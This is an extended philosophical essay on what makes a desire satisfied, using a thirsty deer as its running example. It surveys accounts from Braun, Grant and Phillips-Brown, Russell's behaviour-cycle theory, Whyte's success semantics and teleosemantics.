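### Keeping the words and the content together

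The philosopher David Braun defends the link between the words and the content in two ways. First, he argues that Fiona doesn't, strictly speaking, want to catch a fish. He distinguishes what a speaker *says* from what she *asserts*. In his example, a teacher named Sarah tells her seminar that she wants everyone to arrive on time for the next meeting. If "everyone" always means everyone in the universe, what she says is false, but she still asserts something true about her students. Fiona might likewise say something false about fish and assert something true about meal-sized fish.

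Grant and Phillips-Brown consider what would happen if someone applied this distinction to Millie. The test they suggest is whether the speaker would take her words back when challenged. Sarah would concede that she doesn't want everyone in the universe to turn up on time. Brigitte, who tells people at a party in London that she lives in Paris, would also have to back down, because she lives just outside the city limits. But Yannick, who says he lives in Paris, has nothing to retract when someone points out that he lives in the Marais, a district of Paris. Millie is like Yannick, because she can add that she wants fresh milk without taking back that she wants milk.

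In a second defence, Braun accepts that Fiona wants to catch a fish, but says she has two desires. She wants to catch a meal-sized fish, and if she thinks about it, she will realise that she can't do that without catching a fish, so she wants to catch a fish as well. Catching a minnow satisfies the second desire, even though the first remains unsatisfied and Fiona is disappointed. Farokhi Kakesh objects that Braun uses the agent's feelings to explain the case away, and that feelings are a poor guide to whether a desire is satisfied.

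Braun might manage without the feelings, but Trina's case would still be a problem for him. If she had a separate desire to have a tree planted, one that a bonsai would satisfy, she should see at least some point in accepting the bonsai, but she sees none. Braun could reply that she wanted a tree only as a means to hiding the statue, and that she drops the desire for a tree once she learns that only bonsais are available. He would then have a hard time explaining why "I want a tree planted today" still sounds true when she says it knowing this.

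Farokhi Kakesh rejects both of Braun's defences and offers another. Jamie wants a Persian rug for his living room. He says he wants a Persian rug, and his mother gives him one to hang on the wall. Farokhi Kakesh distinguishes two readings of his words: he wants a particular rug or type of rug (*de re*), or he wants to have a Persian rug, whichever it may be (*de dicto*). W. V. Quine drew the same contrast between wanting a certain sloop (a kind of sailing boat) and wanting "relief from slooplessness". Jamie doesn't want mere relief from ruglessness, so the *de dicto* reading is false. What he meant by "I have a Persian rug" hasn't come true, and his desire is unsatisfied, as the standard view implies.

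On this account, Millie doesn't believe that drinking the spoiled milk would bring about what she wants, so her refusal is no evidence against the standard view. Farokhi Kakesh adds that her dispositions depend on what she wants, so they can't settle what she wants. But Grant and Phillips-Brown use the dispositions as evidence of the satisfaction condition, which is reasonable even if the desire explains the dispositions. Similarly, a fever can be evidence of an infection because the infection causes it.

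It is also odd to deny that Jamie now has a Persian rug. Trina has no particular tree in mind, since any tree tall enough to hide the statue would do. Farokhi Kakesh allows for this by saying that a *de re* desire can be for a *type* of thing, but "a tree of the type that would hide the statue" is just a fuller description of what Trina wants. Fara reached much the same conclusion, that a desire's content is more specific than the words used to report it.

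The two sides are closer than they seem, because Grant and Phillips-Brown agree that Millie has a desire that is satisfied in exactly the situations in which some proposition is true, perhaps the proposition that she drinks fresh milk. They deny that "drink milk" expresses that proposition. They don't decide whether the mismatch is between the words and what she wants, between what she wants and the content of her desire, or between that content and the satisfaction condition. In either of the first two cases, a desire is still satisfied when its content comes true, but we can't determine that content from the words.

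Fara, in an earlier paper published under the name Delia Graff, proposed that someone wants *p* whenever they have a desire whose content entails *p*. This repairs the link in Millie's case, since drinking fresh milk entails drinking milk. But Grant and Phillips-Brown point out that a person may want to die quickly, if die they must, without wanting to die. Booth (2023), in *Underspecifying Desires*, also defends the idea that *p* can be necessary for satisfying a desire without being sufficient, and proposes a new account of what "want" means to allow for it. Phillips-Brown, in *Desiderative Lockeanism*, adds that what we can truly say a person wants varies with the context.

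### What "it wants water" leaves out

Suppose a thirsty deer walks past a stinking pool on its way to the stream. It still wants water, but we can't tell from that description whether drinking from the pool would have satisfied it. The description can be true whether the deer wants any water at all, clean water, or clean water that stays in its stomach. Similarly, when Millie says "I want to drink milk", we can't tell from her words whether spoiled milk would satisfy her.

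We can ask Jamie for more detail. Farokhi Kakesh imagines someone asking Jamie whether a stolen rug would do, or one that gave his family a fatal skin disease, and the questions could go on indefinitely. With a deer, we have to offer different kinds of water and see what it does. If it refuses to drink from a smelly pool, it may be like Portia, attracted by the water but more strongly repelled by the smell, or like Trina, with no interest in that water at all. We can then watch what it does when it isn't thirsty. If it still avoids the pool, the smell probably repels it. If it wanders through the pool without concern, it is more likely to be indifferent, though it may object to smelly water only in its mouth.

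Accepting an offer can be ambiguous too. Suppose Jamie's partner brings home a rug with a slightly different pattern from the one Jamie had in mind, and Jamie is happy with it. Farokhi Kakesh offers two explanations. Jamie may have compromised, so that his original desire went unsatisfied and a new, less demanding one replaced it. Or he may have been wrong about his original desire, which was never so particular about the pattern. Similarly, if a deer that has only ever drunk from streams now accepts water from a trough, either its thirst was never for stream water in particular or the deer has adjusted.

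A satisfaction condition must be at least exact enough to reflect the differences that the agent's dispositions reflect. If Millie would drink fresh milk but not spoiled milk, and her other desires don't explain why, her desire must distinguish between them. Beyond that, Grant and Phillips-Brown leave open which ways of getting *p* count. A deer may have no disposition towards some kinds of water, because it has never met anything like them and nothing about it determines how it would respond. If its desire has a single group of satisfying situations, some fact must still determine whether each of these cases belongs to the group. If there is no such fact, several groups describe the desire equally well. These groups may all include clean water from the stream and exclude an empty trough, so the desire can have a satisfaction condition that is definite enough for most purposes but not perfectly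 exact.

### Desires that lapse

Shaw's Tom wants to eat but then loses the desire. In one version of the story he eats anyway, to avoid offending his host. In another he goes to bed without eating. On the view that his desire was satisfied if and only if he ate, it was satisfied in the first version and frustrated in the second. The philosophers Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley find both verdicts plainly wrong.

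They hold that a desire can be *cancelled*, which leaves it neither satisfied nor frustrated. On their view, a desire relates a person to two propositions, its object and a condition on which it applies. The object of Tom's desire is that he eats, and the condition is that he still wants to. When he loses his appetite, the condition fails and the desire is cancelled. An unconditional desire has a condition that always holds. A blog post about their article, *Desires with Presuppositions* (2008), gives the examples of wanting an ice cream later if one still feels like it, and of a child who wants Santa to have a nice Christmas.

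Shaw notes that Tom's desire depends on his still having a desire to eat, but that desire is itself conditional in the same way, so McDaniel and Bradley have to make their analysis more complex. Shaw thinks we can avoid this by separating several concepts of satisfaction. When we call Tom's desire satisfied, we might mean that what he wanted has come true or that his state of desire has a true content, and these two usually go together. We might also mean, as when we say in everyday talk that an appetite is satisfied, that the desire has ended in the normal way. A pill that erases hunger would not count as a normal ending. What is normal depends on the biological function of appetites, not on how they most often end.

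| | What Tom wanted came true | McDaniel and Bradley's view | The desire ended normally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom eats, and his hunger ends as a result | Yes | Satisfied | Yes |
| Tom loses his hunger, then eats to please his host | Yes | Cancelled | No |
| Tom loses his hunger and goes to bed | No | Cancelled | No |
| Tom eats, but his hunger is insatiable | Yes | Satisfied | No |

In the second row, Tom ate, so what he wanted came true. But eating didn't end his hunger, which had already gone. Shaw compares this to a song, which can't end once it is over. Saying that Tom's desire was satisfied and that it wasn't is a contradiction only if we use "satisfied" in the same sense both times. In the third row the desire is unsatisfied in either sense, and Shaw suspects that "frustrated" sounds wrong because it suggests that Tom *feels* frustrated. Farokhi Kakesh argues similarly that a girl who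 wanted to become an actress and forgot about it as she grew up has an unsatisfied past desire, even if she has no regrets.

Shaw suggests that the real difference between Tom's hunger and other desires may be in the reasons they give us. Once Tom's hunger has gone, it gives nobody a reason to make sure he eats. But if Alice wanted David Bowie's "Heroes" played at her funeral, her executor has some reason to play it even though Alice no longer wants anything. This explains the contrast without adding a second proposition to every desire. It is less helpful for the child's desire about Santa, who doesn't exist. The child still has the desire, so distinguishing between a desire's content being true and the desire ending normally doesn't help to explain why "frustrated" seems the wrong word. Shaw doesn't claim to have ruled out every example that might support McDaniel and Bradley's view, and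 the child's desire looks like a better example than Tom's hunger.

If a thirsty deer falls asleep and wakes up no longer thirsty, McDaniel and Bradley can say that its desire was cancelled, and Shaw can say that it ended abnormally. We can't tell from either description whether the deer had wanted to drink or to be filled. Normal endings can also mislead us about what was desired. Shaw points out that a snack before a late dinner can end the desire to eat for a while without making anyone full. If that counts as satisfying the desire, wanting to eat doesn't always include wanting to feel full, even though we often feel full when the desire goes.

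### Water and H2O

Treating a content as a group of possible situations makes some desires hard to distinguish. If water is H2O in every possible situation, as many philosophers believe, then any situation in which someone drinks water is one in which they drink H2O. The desire to drink water and the desire to drink H2O would then have the same content. But a man who knows no chemistry might gladly drink from a bottle labelled "water" and refuse one labelled "H2O".

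A defender of these coarse contents can say that the man's beliefs are responsible, since he wants water but doesn't realise that the second bottle contains it. Others would distinguish the contents themselves. Graff (2003), in *Desires, Scope and Tense*, describes a proposal by the linguist Richard Larson and the philosopher Gabriel Segal that a proposition consists of a sentence's structure together with what its parts stand for. Lois Lane can then want to marry Superman without wanting to marry Clark Kent, because the two propositions contain different names for the same man.

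Finer contents don't solve every problem of this kind. Graff considers the sentence "Harry wants to be the mayor of Kenai", which normally describes an ambition to hold office but could describe a bizarre wish to turn into the person who is mayor now. Wording the two propositions differently, as "be the mayor" and "be identical to the mayor", doesn't explain the difference, because being identical to the mayor just is being the mayor. Graff tentatively suggests that the desires concern different times. Harry may want to be the mayor at some later date, or to be, at some later date, the person who is mayor today. An election could satisfy the first desire, but if nobody can turn into somebody else, nothing could satisfy the second. So the desires differ in the situations that would satisfy them, although the wording hides this.

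Impossible desires are a harder test for coarse contents. No possible situation satisfies a wish to turn into the current mayor or a wish to find the largest whole number. If a wish's content is just the set of situations that satisfy it, these two wishes have the same empty content, though they are obviously different.

We can still tell the five candidates for thirst apart because different situations satisfy them, as the opening in the gullet, the stomach tube and the drug show. We would need finer contents only to ask whether the deer thinks of what it drinks as water or as H2O, and it is hard to see what that difference could be in an animal that knows no chemistry and uses no labels.

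### Wanting a thing and wanting something to happen

The standard view assumes that desires have propositions as contents, but we often say that an animal wants a *thing*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Transitive Verbs* covers verbs, such as "want", that can take a direct object like this. One treatment it discusses, *propositionalism*, would read "the deer wants water" as "the deer wants to have water" or something similar.

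Spelling out "something similar" is difficult because we have to supply a verb, and "have", "drink" and "be filled with" give different satisfaction conditions. Choosing the verb is therefore a large part of deciding what thirst is for. A deer standing in the stream has plenty of water in one sense, but its thirst isn't satisfied. Plato's *Republic* describes thirst as simply for drink, which names a thing, while his *Philebus* adds a verb by calling it a desire to be filled with drink.

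Some philosophers conclude that wanting a thing doesn't always reduce to wanting something to be so. That may be right as an account of the deer's state of mind, since the deer might be drawn to the water without representing any fact about itself and the water. But we would still need to say when its desire is satisfied. The mere existence of water doesn't satisfy it, so the deer must come to stand in some relation to the water, and we would still have to say which one. Lycan, in *In What Sense is Desire a Propositional Attitude?*, agrees that the content of a desire works differently from the content of a belief in several important ways, but denies that we should therefore stop calling desires propositional. Grant and Phillips-Brown's argument doesn't depend on whether desires are propositional, because we can restate it in terms of wanting to do something rather than wanting something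 to be so.

### What the standard view leaves unexplained

Suppose that the deer's thirst is satisfied exactly when fresh water fills its stomach. The standard view explains what it means for the thirst to have that satisfaction condition, but not why the thirst has that condition rather than the condition that the deer swallows, or that a dry feeling goes away. Beliefs raise the same problem. The belief that there is a stream behind the trees is true if and only if there is one, but this doesn't explain what makes some state of the deer's brain a belief about a stream.

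Grant and Phillips-Brown's principle connects satisfaction conditions with behaviour, but it doesn't explain what gives a desire its satisfaction condition. They don't assume that desires are dispositions, and they use the principle to find evidence about a satisfaction condition that the desire already has. The principle also refers to the agent's beliefs, so applying it to a deer brings back the trade-off between belief and desire. A theory of content has to identify something about the deer, its history or its surroundings that gives its thirst one satisfaction condition and not another. Bertrand Russell proposed that an animal desires whatever result ends its restless activity.

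## Content as whatever ends the behaviour

A thirsty deer wanders until it finds water, drinks, and then lies down. Russell (1921), in *The Analysis of Mind*, builds a theory of desire on sequences like this. He calls such a sequence a *behaviour-cycle*, meaning a series of movements that tends to cause some result and continues until it has caused it, unless death, an accident or another behaviour-cycle interrupts. The *purpose* of the cycle is the result that ends it, normally by bringing rest, or *quiescence*. To say that the deer desires something is to say that this thing is the purpose of its current cycle. If this is right, an observer can break the circle between belief and desire, because it seems they can find out what ended the deer's search without knowing what the deer believed.

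In people, and presumably in animals, the cycle starts with *discomfort*, by which Russell means a sensation that causes movements which tend to end it. A pleasant sensation causes no movement, or only movements that prolong it. Desire is therefore "a push, not a pull". A hungry cat in a cage doesn't need to picture the fish outside, and a bird building its first nest can't be aiming at fledglings it knows nothing about. People who reflect on their behaviour come to think that they had the end in mind all along.

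### Being wrong about what one wants

For Russell, a desire is conscious only if the agent also has a true belief about what will end the discomfort. We can learn what will end it only from experience, so we can be wrong about our own desires. Mistakes are unlikely with hunger, because everyone has had plenty of experience with it, but common with sexual desire in people who have little experience of it.

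He was impressed by psychoanalysts, who trusted what their patients did over what they said. People who favour harsh punishment may believe they want to reform criminals, while their actions serve an impulse to hurt those they hate. In another example, a jilted lover is too vain to admit he wants revenge and decides he wants to travel. The false belief produces a real desire to travel, since it sends him round the world, but satisfying that desire leaves him restless. He finds the East disappointing until he hears that somebody has jilted the woman too.

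The theory is attractive in cases like this, where a person gets what he said he wanted and keeps searching. It is less helpful with thirst. The deer swallows, its stomach fills, the feeling of thirst stops, and then the deer rests. Each event leads to quiescence through the next, and nothing in the theory favours an earlier event over a later one as what the deer desires. Russell says that hunger requires only food in general, which suggests that thirst is for drink, but his definition of discomfort refers to the end of the sensation, which suggests that thirst is for relief.

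This criterion narrows the candidates a little. If the deer stops drinking before its body has absorbed the water, restored water balance can't have ended the search. The pleasure of drinking hardly counts as a separate candidate, because a pleasant experience, on this definition, is just one the animal doesn't try to escape. The remaining candidates are drinking, being filled and relief.

### The punch in the stomach

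Ludwig Wittgenstein objected that if he wanted an apple, and somebody punched him in the stomach and took away his appetite, the theory would imply that he had wanted the punch. In *Ludwig's Punch and Bertie's Comeback*, Baumann finds two complaints here: that the theory treats ending a desire as the same thing as satisfying it, and that it gives the wrong account of how a wish is connected to its object. I can learn only from experience whether an apple would stop my hunger pangs, but I don't need experience to know that getting an apple would satisfy my wish for one. For Wittgenstein, that connection is logical and holds even if I never get an apple.

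He also pointed out that people sometimes say, "I wished for an apple but a pear has satisfied me." They mean that the pear left them content although they never got what they wished for. On Russell's theory this makes no sense, because if the pear ended the search, they wanted a pear. (Baumann says that a wish like this was satisfied but not *fulfilled*. Most of the philosophers discussed earlier use "satisfied" for what he calls "fulfilled".)

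The point about logic is correct. Once we describe a state as a wish for an apple, it follows that an apple would satisfy it. But Russell asked what makes a state of a person or a deer a wish for an apple, which this doesn't explain. The pear is a harder problem for him, because any answer to his question has to allow that something other than the object of a desire can end it pleasantly.

Russell had already used a similar objection in 1913 against William James's account of knowledge, as Griffin (2015) points out in *Russell's Neutral Monist Theory of Desire*. Russell imagines that he sets off to look for his dog in the next street and falls into a coal cellar, into which the dog has also fallen. He has found the dog, but he can't be said to have known where it was. Griffin changes the story so that the dog isn't in the cellar. The fall still ends the search, so on Russell's later theory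 of desire it appears to be what he wanted.

His most likely defence is that the punch and the fall are accidents, which interrupt a behaviour-cycle without completing it. He defines an accident as mechanical movement caused by purely physical laws. But physical laws are at work whenever an animal moves. In Griffin's example, a bottle slips from someone's fingers. The bottle falls the same way whether they lost their grip or let go on purpose, and we call it an accident because we already know they wanted a drink.

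Interruptions by other behaviour-cycles are no easier to spot. Someone goes to the fruit bowl for a banana, finds none, and eats an apple. To an observer, this looks like a clear case of wanting an apple.

Another defence relies on the word "tends". Searches for apples rarely end in punches, so perhaps the purpose of a cycle is whatever usually ends cycles of that kind. Griffin replies that we would first have to pick out the searches for apples, and under the theory we can do that only by looking at how they end. Regular failure would also count as success. A police force that hardly ever catches anyone would want criminals to escape, and a man who sets out to do 75 push-ups but always gives up at 50 would have wanted to do 50. The theory does better with deer, since they usually find water. But in a long drought most of a deer's searches might end in exhaustion, and we wouldn't conclude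 that it now wanted to collapse.

Adding a mental image of the thing desired wouldn't help much, even if Russell had allowed it. Griffin imagines a fugitive whose image of a policeman makes him hide in shadows and drive through red lights until a real policeman stops him. The image started the behaviour cycle and the thing pictured ended it, but the fugitive didn't want to be arrested.

### Endings that teach the animal something

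Russell noticed that an animal falling off a cliff also struggles for a while and then lies still. He denied that it wanted to hit the ground, partly because animals that survive a fall tend not to repeat it. In *The Normal Rewards of Success* (1991), the philosopher Jamie Whyte makes a similar consideration part of the theory of content.

Whyte applies it only to *basic* desires, of which a desire for chocolate might be one. Chandler (2006), in *Whyte on desire fulfilment conditions*, reconstructs the idea as follows. An outcome is the satisfaction condition of a desire if and only if:

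- the desire causes some action, the action causes the outcome, and the outcome extinguishes the desire; and
- the extinction makes the desire more likely to cause the same action in future.

The second clause is about *reinforcement*. If I want chocolate and find some in the fridge, the desire goes away, and next time I want chocolate I'm more likely to go to the fridge.

Suppose the apple was on my neighbour's tree. My desire caused me to reach for it, he punched me for reaching, and the punch took away my appetite. The first clause holds, but the second doesn't, because next time I will probably leave his tree alone. The second clause also excludes Chandler's example of sour milk, which can put a hungry person off eating without encouraging them to drink it again.

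Drinking can also fail to end a desire that it seems to satisfy. Shojaeenejad (2017), in *Success Semantics*, discusses someone who wants a cup of tea, drinks it, and wants more. Whyte answers that a new desire has replaced the first, or that there were two desires from the start. That is plausible for a second cup of tea, but less so for Matthen's organism that is always hungry and eats as constantly as it breathes. Whyte could say that each mouthful satisfies one hunger and another immediately begins, but the only reason to divide the hunger this way is that the theory requires a desire that ends.

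Reinforcement that serves some other purpose is also a problem. Shojaeenejad points out that a disgusting video can take away a person's hunger late at night. Normally this wouldn't encourage them to watch more videos, but it might if they were trying not to eat. The formula then implies that their hunger was a desire to watch disgusting videos. Shojaeenejad replies that the reinforcement serves a different desire, not to be hungry. This is surely right, but to sort reinforcement by the desire it serves, we seem to need to know already what the desires are for.

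### Learning that happened and learning that would happen

Fred Dretske had proposed a similar account in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). According to Shojaeenejad, the main difference is that Dretske appeals to an animal's actual history of learning, while Whyte asks what *would* reinforce its behaviour. Suppose a mouse has learned to press a button when it is hungry and a person is in the room. For Dretske, what the mouse now wants depends on what rewarded its pressing in the past. His account therefore partly resembles theories that trace content to a history of selection.

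The two accounts disagree about Swampman, an accidental copy of a human being. He has no past and has never learned anything, so on Dretske's account he doesn't want water, however thirsty he looks. On Whyte's account he can want it straight away, provided that drinking would extinguish his thirst and reinforce what he did to get the drink.

A newborn fawn is a less exotic example. If the content of its thirst depends on past rewards, the thirst has no content until the fawn has drunk something. Plato's *Philebus* implies something similar about someone who is empty for the first time. Whyte can say that the fawn wants something from the start, even though it doesn't know what. This seems better if the fawn's first thirst is the same kind of state as its second. Dretske's version has the advantage of relying on events that took place, whereas it can be hard to know what would have rewarded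 an animal that has never had the chance to learn.

Whyte's formula at least gives experimenters a way to investigate what thirst is for. They would give an animal one result of drinking without the others and see whether that result both ends its thirst and encourages it to repeat what it did. If only swallowing does both, thirst is for drink, and if only a full stomach does, thirst is for filling the stomach. Restored water balance also becomes a serious candidate again if it can reinforce an action despite arriving late.

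But several results might meet both clauses, and the formula wouldn't determine which one the thirst is for. Or one result might end the thirst while another reinforced the behaviour, in which case no result would meet both clauses and the thirst would have no content.

Relief is hard to count as the content of a desire, because the outcome has to *cause* the desire to end. If feeling thirsty is the same as being thirsty, the end of the feeling is the end of the desire and can't also be its cause. So here too, defenders of relief need a separate sensation, such as a dry mouth.

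### Cherries nobody notices

Whyte saw that his formula needed more work. In one of his counterexamples, a woman wants to possess some cherries and someone slips them into her handbag while she isn't looking. She has what she wanted, but since she doesn't know it, her desire continues and nothing reinforces what she did. In another, she wants to eat real cherries and eats imitations she can't tell apart from them. Her desire goes away and she will order from the same seller again, but she hasn't had what she wanted.

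Shojaeenejad adds the example of a fraud victim who sends money to a fake investment service. Seeing the numbers rise on his screen calms his desire to be richer, at least for a time, and encourages him to send more.

Whyte answers that a desire's content depends on what would end and reinforce the desire in *normal* conditions. He can't define normal conditions as those in which people feel satisfied only when they have got what they want, because that would presuppose what the desire is for. He also can't define them as the usual conditions, because people might usually be mistaken, as they would be if everyone in town unknowingly bought imitation cherries.

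He proposes instead that the outcome must still end and reinforce the desire no matter how much the agent's perception improves. With better perception, the woman would notice the cherries in her bag, and imitations would no longer fool her.

Anandi Hattiangadi objects that we can't decide what counts as an improvement in someone's perception without assuming what they want. Whyte could reply that an improvement is any increase in the ability to tell things apart, which doesn't refer to desires. But then the woman's desire for cherries depends on what would satisfy her if she could see subatomic particles, which seems irrelevant. If we count only improvements that help her recognise genuine cherries, we choose them because we already know that she wants genuine cherries. Better perception might also change her desires. Someone who now enjoys all kinds of cherries might become fussy about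 acidity if her sense of taste improved, but this wouldn't show that she had been fussy all along.

The trouble is worse with the deer. Suppose it drinks sea water, and we imagine improving its perception so that it can sense how much usable water its body holds. If it wants its water balance restored, its thirst presumably wouldn't go away. If it only wants to drink, it might be content, as a smoker can enjoy a cigarette while knowing what it does to the lungs. The thought experiment was supposed to tell us what the deer's thirst is for, but we need to know that already to work out what the improved deer would do. Hattiangadi's objection therefore seems right about thirst, even if some improvements in perception can be described without mentioning desires.

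### From thirst to everything else

Many desires can't be basic. If a woman wants her family to cremate her, nothing that satisfies the desire can reinforce her behaviour. Whyte hoped to explain the content of such desires through beliefs, using *success semantics*, the theory that the content of a belief depends on what would make actions based on it succeed. The idea goes back to Frank Ramsey, who in 1927 discussed a chicken that avoids a certain kind of caterpillar. Avoiding the caterpillars is useful if and only if they are poisonous, so Ramsey says we might call the avoidance a belief that they are poisonous.

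Chandler sets out Whyte's plan in three steps:

1. Extinction and reinforcement give us the satisfaction conditions of basic desires.
2. A belief is true in whatever circumstances would ensure that actions based on it satisfy *any* desire that combines with it to cause them.
3. Every other desire is for whatever its actions would be sure to bring about if the beliefs behind them were true.

He argues that we can't get from the first step to the third. Suppose a woman believes that there is a river at the bottom of the hill. When she is thirsty, she goes down the hill to drink because of this belief. She also wants to be buried beside running water, and the same belief leads her to buy a plot there. To find the content of the belief at step 2, we need to know what would satisfy both desires. But the desire about her burial isn't basic, so we won't know what it is for until step 3, and we can't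 take step 3 without the content of the belief. If the belief had guided only what she did when thirsty, we could have worked out its content, but there would then be no further desire to explain with it.

Whyte might reply that we should use thirst alone to find the content of the belief. But a lake or a tap at the bottom of the hill would satisfy her thirst just as well as a river. We would conclude that she believes there is something drinkable down there, and that her last wish is to lie beside something drinkable. So Chandler is right that one basic desire isn't enough to settle what she believes and wants, and it isn't obvious that a few more would be.

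Chandler adds that step 3 brings back the problem of by-products, such as the muddied bank.

Step 2 has problems too. Nanay (2012), in *Success semantics*, describes someone who correctly believes there are cookies in the kitchen cupboard but doesn't know the cupboard is locked. The beliefs behind the action are all true, but the action still fails. Whyte's solution is that people who act also believe that nothing stands in their way. Nanay replies that people need only *not* believe that something stands in their way to be willing to try. If we define the extra belief as whatever would guarantee success, then success follows by definition.

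Nanay concludes that we should apply the theory only to the simple mental states that directly guide movement. That is closer to Ramsey's view, since he didn't mean his remark about the chicken to cover beliefs that people express in words.

### Wanting an experience

A more recent version of success semantics keeps Whyte's formula but changes what the most basic desires are for. Shojaeenejad starts with "immediate desires" for experiences, such as the taste of chocolate, rather than for chocolate. Other defenders of this approach call such motives *sensory inclinations* and include the urges involved in itches, hunger and thirst. An experience is the object of a sensory inclination if having it would end the inclination and reinforce whatever led to the experience.

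This deals with the cherries without appealing to better perception. Cherries hidden in a handbag don't satisfy an inclination to taste cherries, because they produce no taste, but imitations with the right taste do. A woman who thinks she craves genuine cherries may discover that imitations please her just as much, in which case she was wrong about the craving, as Russell would have expected. The taste can also satisfy her without her believing that she is tasting cherries. The theory can therefore cover infants and voles, which may have experiences without beliefs about them.

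On this version, thirst is a desire for either relief or the pleasure of drinking. The deer wants to drink, fill its stomach or restore its water balance only as a means, if at all. This has some appeal because it doesn't require a fawn to know anything about its stomach. But it also implies that a perfect illusion of drinking would fully satisfy the deer's desire, at least until the thirst came back. A defender can accept this and say that animals evolved to desire the experience because it usually comes with water.

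The theory still doesn't settle whether the deer wants the feeling of water in its mouth, the movement of its throat or the end of the dryness, because these experiences also arrive together. It also assumes that what rewards the deer is something it feels. If water could reach its stomach unfelt and still end its thirst and teach it to come back, the same formula would suggest that the deer wants to be filled. We could keep the formula by allowing any internal state to be the object of an inclination, but then the deer's water balance would qualify too, and we would lose the reason for singling out relief and pleasure.

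Shojaeenejad builds up the other desires and beliefs in levels. Immediate desires help to fix the content of the simplest beliefs, which in turn help to fix the content of slightly more complex desires, and so on. True beliefs at each level need only make success more likely, so a locked cupboard is no longer a counterexample. Working in levels also avoids Chandler's argument, because the simplest beliefs get their content from immediate desires alone, whatever other desires they later combine with.

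The drawback is that these beliefs are very undemanding. The woman on the hill starts out believing only that going down will lead to certain tastes and feelings. To believe that there is a river there, she must come to think that her experiences have causes outside her, and to care what those causes are. That may be possible, but it is now the hardest part of explaining how anyone can want a river, or a genuine cherry.

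### Knowing what one wants

Baumann agrees with Wittgenstein about content but thinks Russell was partly right. He considers the sentence "I want to eat an apple but that won't satisfy me!" It makes sense if the speaker means that one apple won't be enough, or that she would rather have a steak. But if she means that the apple won't satisfy her in any way, it sounds paradoxical, rather like "It's raining, but I don't believe it."

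Baumann's explanation is that a rational person who believes that she wants something also believes that getting it would satisfy her to some degree. She could be wrong about an apple, for example, because whether it satisfies her is a matter of experience, as Wittgenstein said. Reason connects her *beliefs* about what she wants and what would satisfy her. A reluctant drug addict believes that he wants the drug but also that, all things considered, taking it won't satisfy him, so Baumann regards him as irrational. *Desire's Own Reasons* makes the related proposal that reasons for having a desire are considerations about whether satisfying the desire would also satisfy the person.

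Someone who works for fame after death is a problem for Baumann. She can say, "I want people to remember me, but I'll be dead, so it won't satisfy me," without sounding paradoxical. He could answer that she still finds the outcome worth choosing, and he sometimes puts it that way. But an outcome can be worth choosing without bringing anyone relief or quiescence, so widening his notion of satisfaction in this way takes it further from Russell's. The proposal works best for appetites. Someone who says that she is thirsty but that no drink could satisfy her has probably misdescribed what she feels.

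A thirsty person can therefore use what she has learned about relief to work out what she wants. If water has never helped, she has reason to doubt that she wanted water. The deer may have no beliefs about its own desires, in which case nothing in its mind connects what it wants with what it expects to find satisfying. If we see its thirst end and see that it is content, we have some evidence of what it wanted. But if Wittgenstein is right, a deer can be content without having got what it wanted, just as a man who wished for an apple can be content with a pear. Unlike the man, the deer can't tell us when this has happened.

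## Content as biological function

Russell and Whyte tried to work out what a deer's thirst is for from what ends it. According to another family of theories, thirst is for the useful effect it had for earlier deer, because that effect explains why deer have thirst today. Philosophers call this approach *teleosemantics*, from the Greek word for an end or purpose.

It starts from the idea of a biological function. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped earlier animals to survive and breed, so the heart's function is to pump. Most teleosemanticists say that a trait's function is the effect of earlier traits of that type which explains why natural selection favoured them. Applying this to thirst takes three steps:

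1. Thirst in earlier deer had various effects, such as swallowed water and muddy stream banks.
2. Some of those effects explain why deer with thirst left more descendants than deer without it. The function of thirst is to produce those effects.
3. The satisfaction condition of thirst is the effect that thirst has the function of producing.

This account handles several cases that made trouble for Russell. Punches in the stomach don't explain why hunger spread. Only successful searches for water explain why deer still have thirst, however many searches fail in a drought. The muddy bank isn't part of what thirst is for either, because the mud did nothing for the deer.

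### Desires that are never satisfied

An organ can have a function that it doesn't perform. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a pineal gland whose function is to secrete the hormone melatonin, even though it is too faulty to secrete any. Something can also fail to perform its function almost every time. Papineau (2016) points out in *Teleosemantics* that nearly all sperm die without fertilising an egg, but fertilising eggs is still what sperm are for. The rare successes only have to be valuable enough to make up for the failures.

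So a fawn that is born in a drought and dies without ever drinking can have a thirst with a definite content, even though the thirst is never satisfied. Dretske's account gave such a thirst no content, but in teleosemantics the content depends only on the successes of the fawn's ancestors.

Ruth Millikan published one of the first theories of this kind in 1984. Artiga explains in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* that Millikan places a representation between a *producer*, which makes it, and a *consumer*, which acts on it, and that both have functions. Papineau illustrates this with the alarm calls of vervet monkeys. A monkey that hears the eagle call looks up. Looking up helped earlier monkeys when there was an eagle overhead, so the call means that there is an eagle, even if clouds set off most of the calls. With a desire, the world has to be made to match the representation instead.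 The deer's thirst sets its muscles to work, and their function is to bring about that match. To find out what would match the desire, we look at the occasions when acting on thirst benefited earlier deer. Millikan calls the conditions on such occasions *Normal*, capitalised because they may be far from usual.

Papineau treats a desire as a consumer of beliefs, which it uses to choose actions. The desire's function is to achieve a particular result, and the beliefs that guide it represent whatever conditions would make the chosen actions achieve that result. If thirst has the function of getting water into the body, then the state that sends a thirsty monkey to the stream is a belief that there is water in the stream. This offers a way out of the circle between belief and desire, because selection determines what the desire is for before we ask what the animal believes. The belief and the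 desire can also succeed separately. In Papineau's example, the stream has dried up but the monkey comes across a pool on the way, so its thirst fulfils its function although its belief was false.

Desires that nobody has ever satisfied are harder for teleosemantics to explain. A woman who wants to live on Mars can't owe this desire to ancestors who lived there. Many teleosemanticists allow other kinds of selection to create functions, including learning and the spread of ideas through a culture, and *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) compares training a language model to natural selection. But none of these helps if no one has yet satisfied the desire. A better reply is that a new desire gets its function from the mechanism that formed it, much as an antibody can have the function of fighting a virus that no earlier antibody ever met. We would still have to say which outcome the new desire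 has the function of bringing about, and we can't determine that directly from past successes.

### Too many useful effects

Schulte (2019), in *Naturalizing the content of desire*, observes that most philosophers who want a scientific account of content assume that some version of step 3 is correct, but he considers it deeply problematic. One difficulty is that step 3 refers to "the effect" that thirst has the function of producing, but drinking had a chain of useful effects. It wet the deer's mouth, filled its stomach, diluted its blood, kept it alive and let it reproduce. Every link helps to explain why selection favoured thirst. Relief and pleasure may also belong in the chain, if they taught earlier deer to go back to the water.

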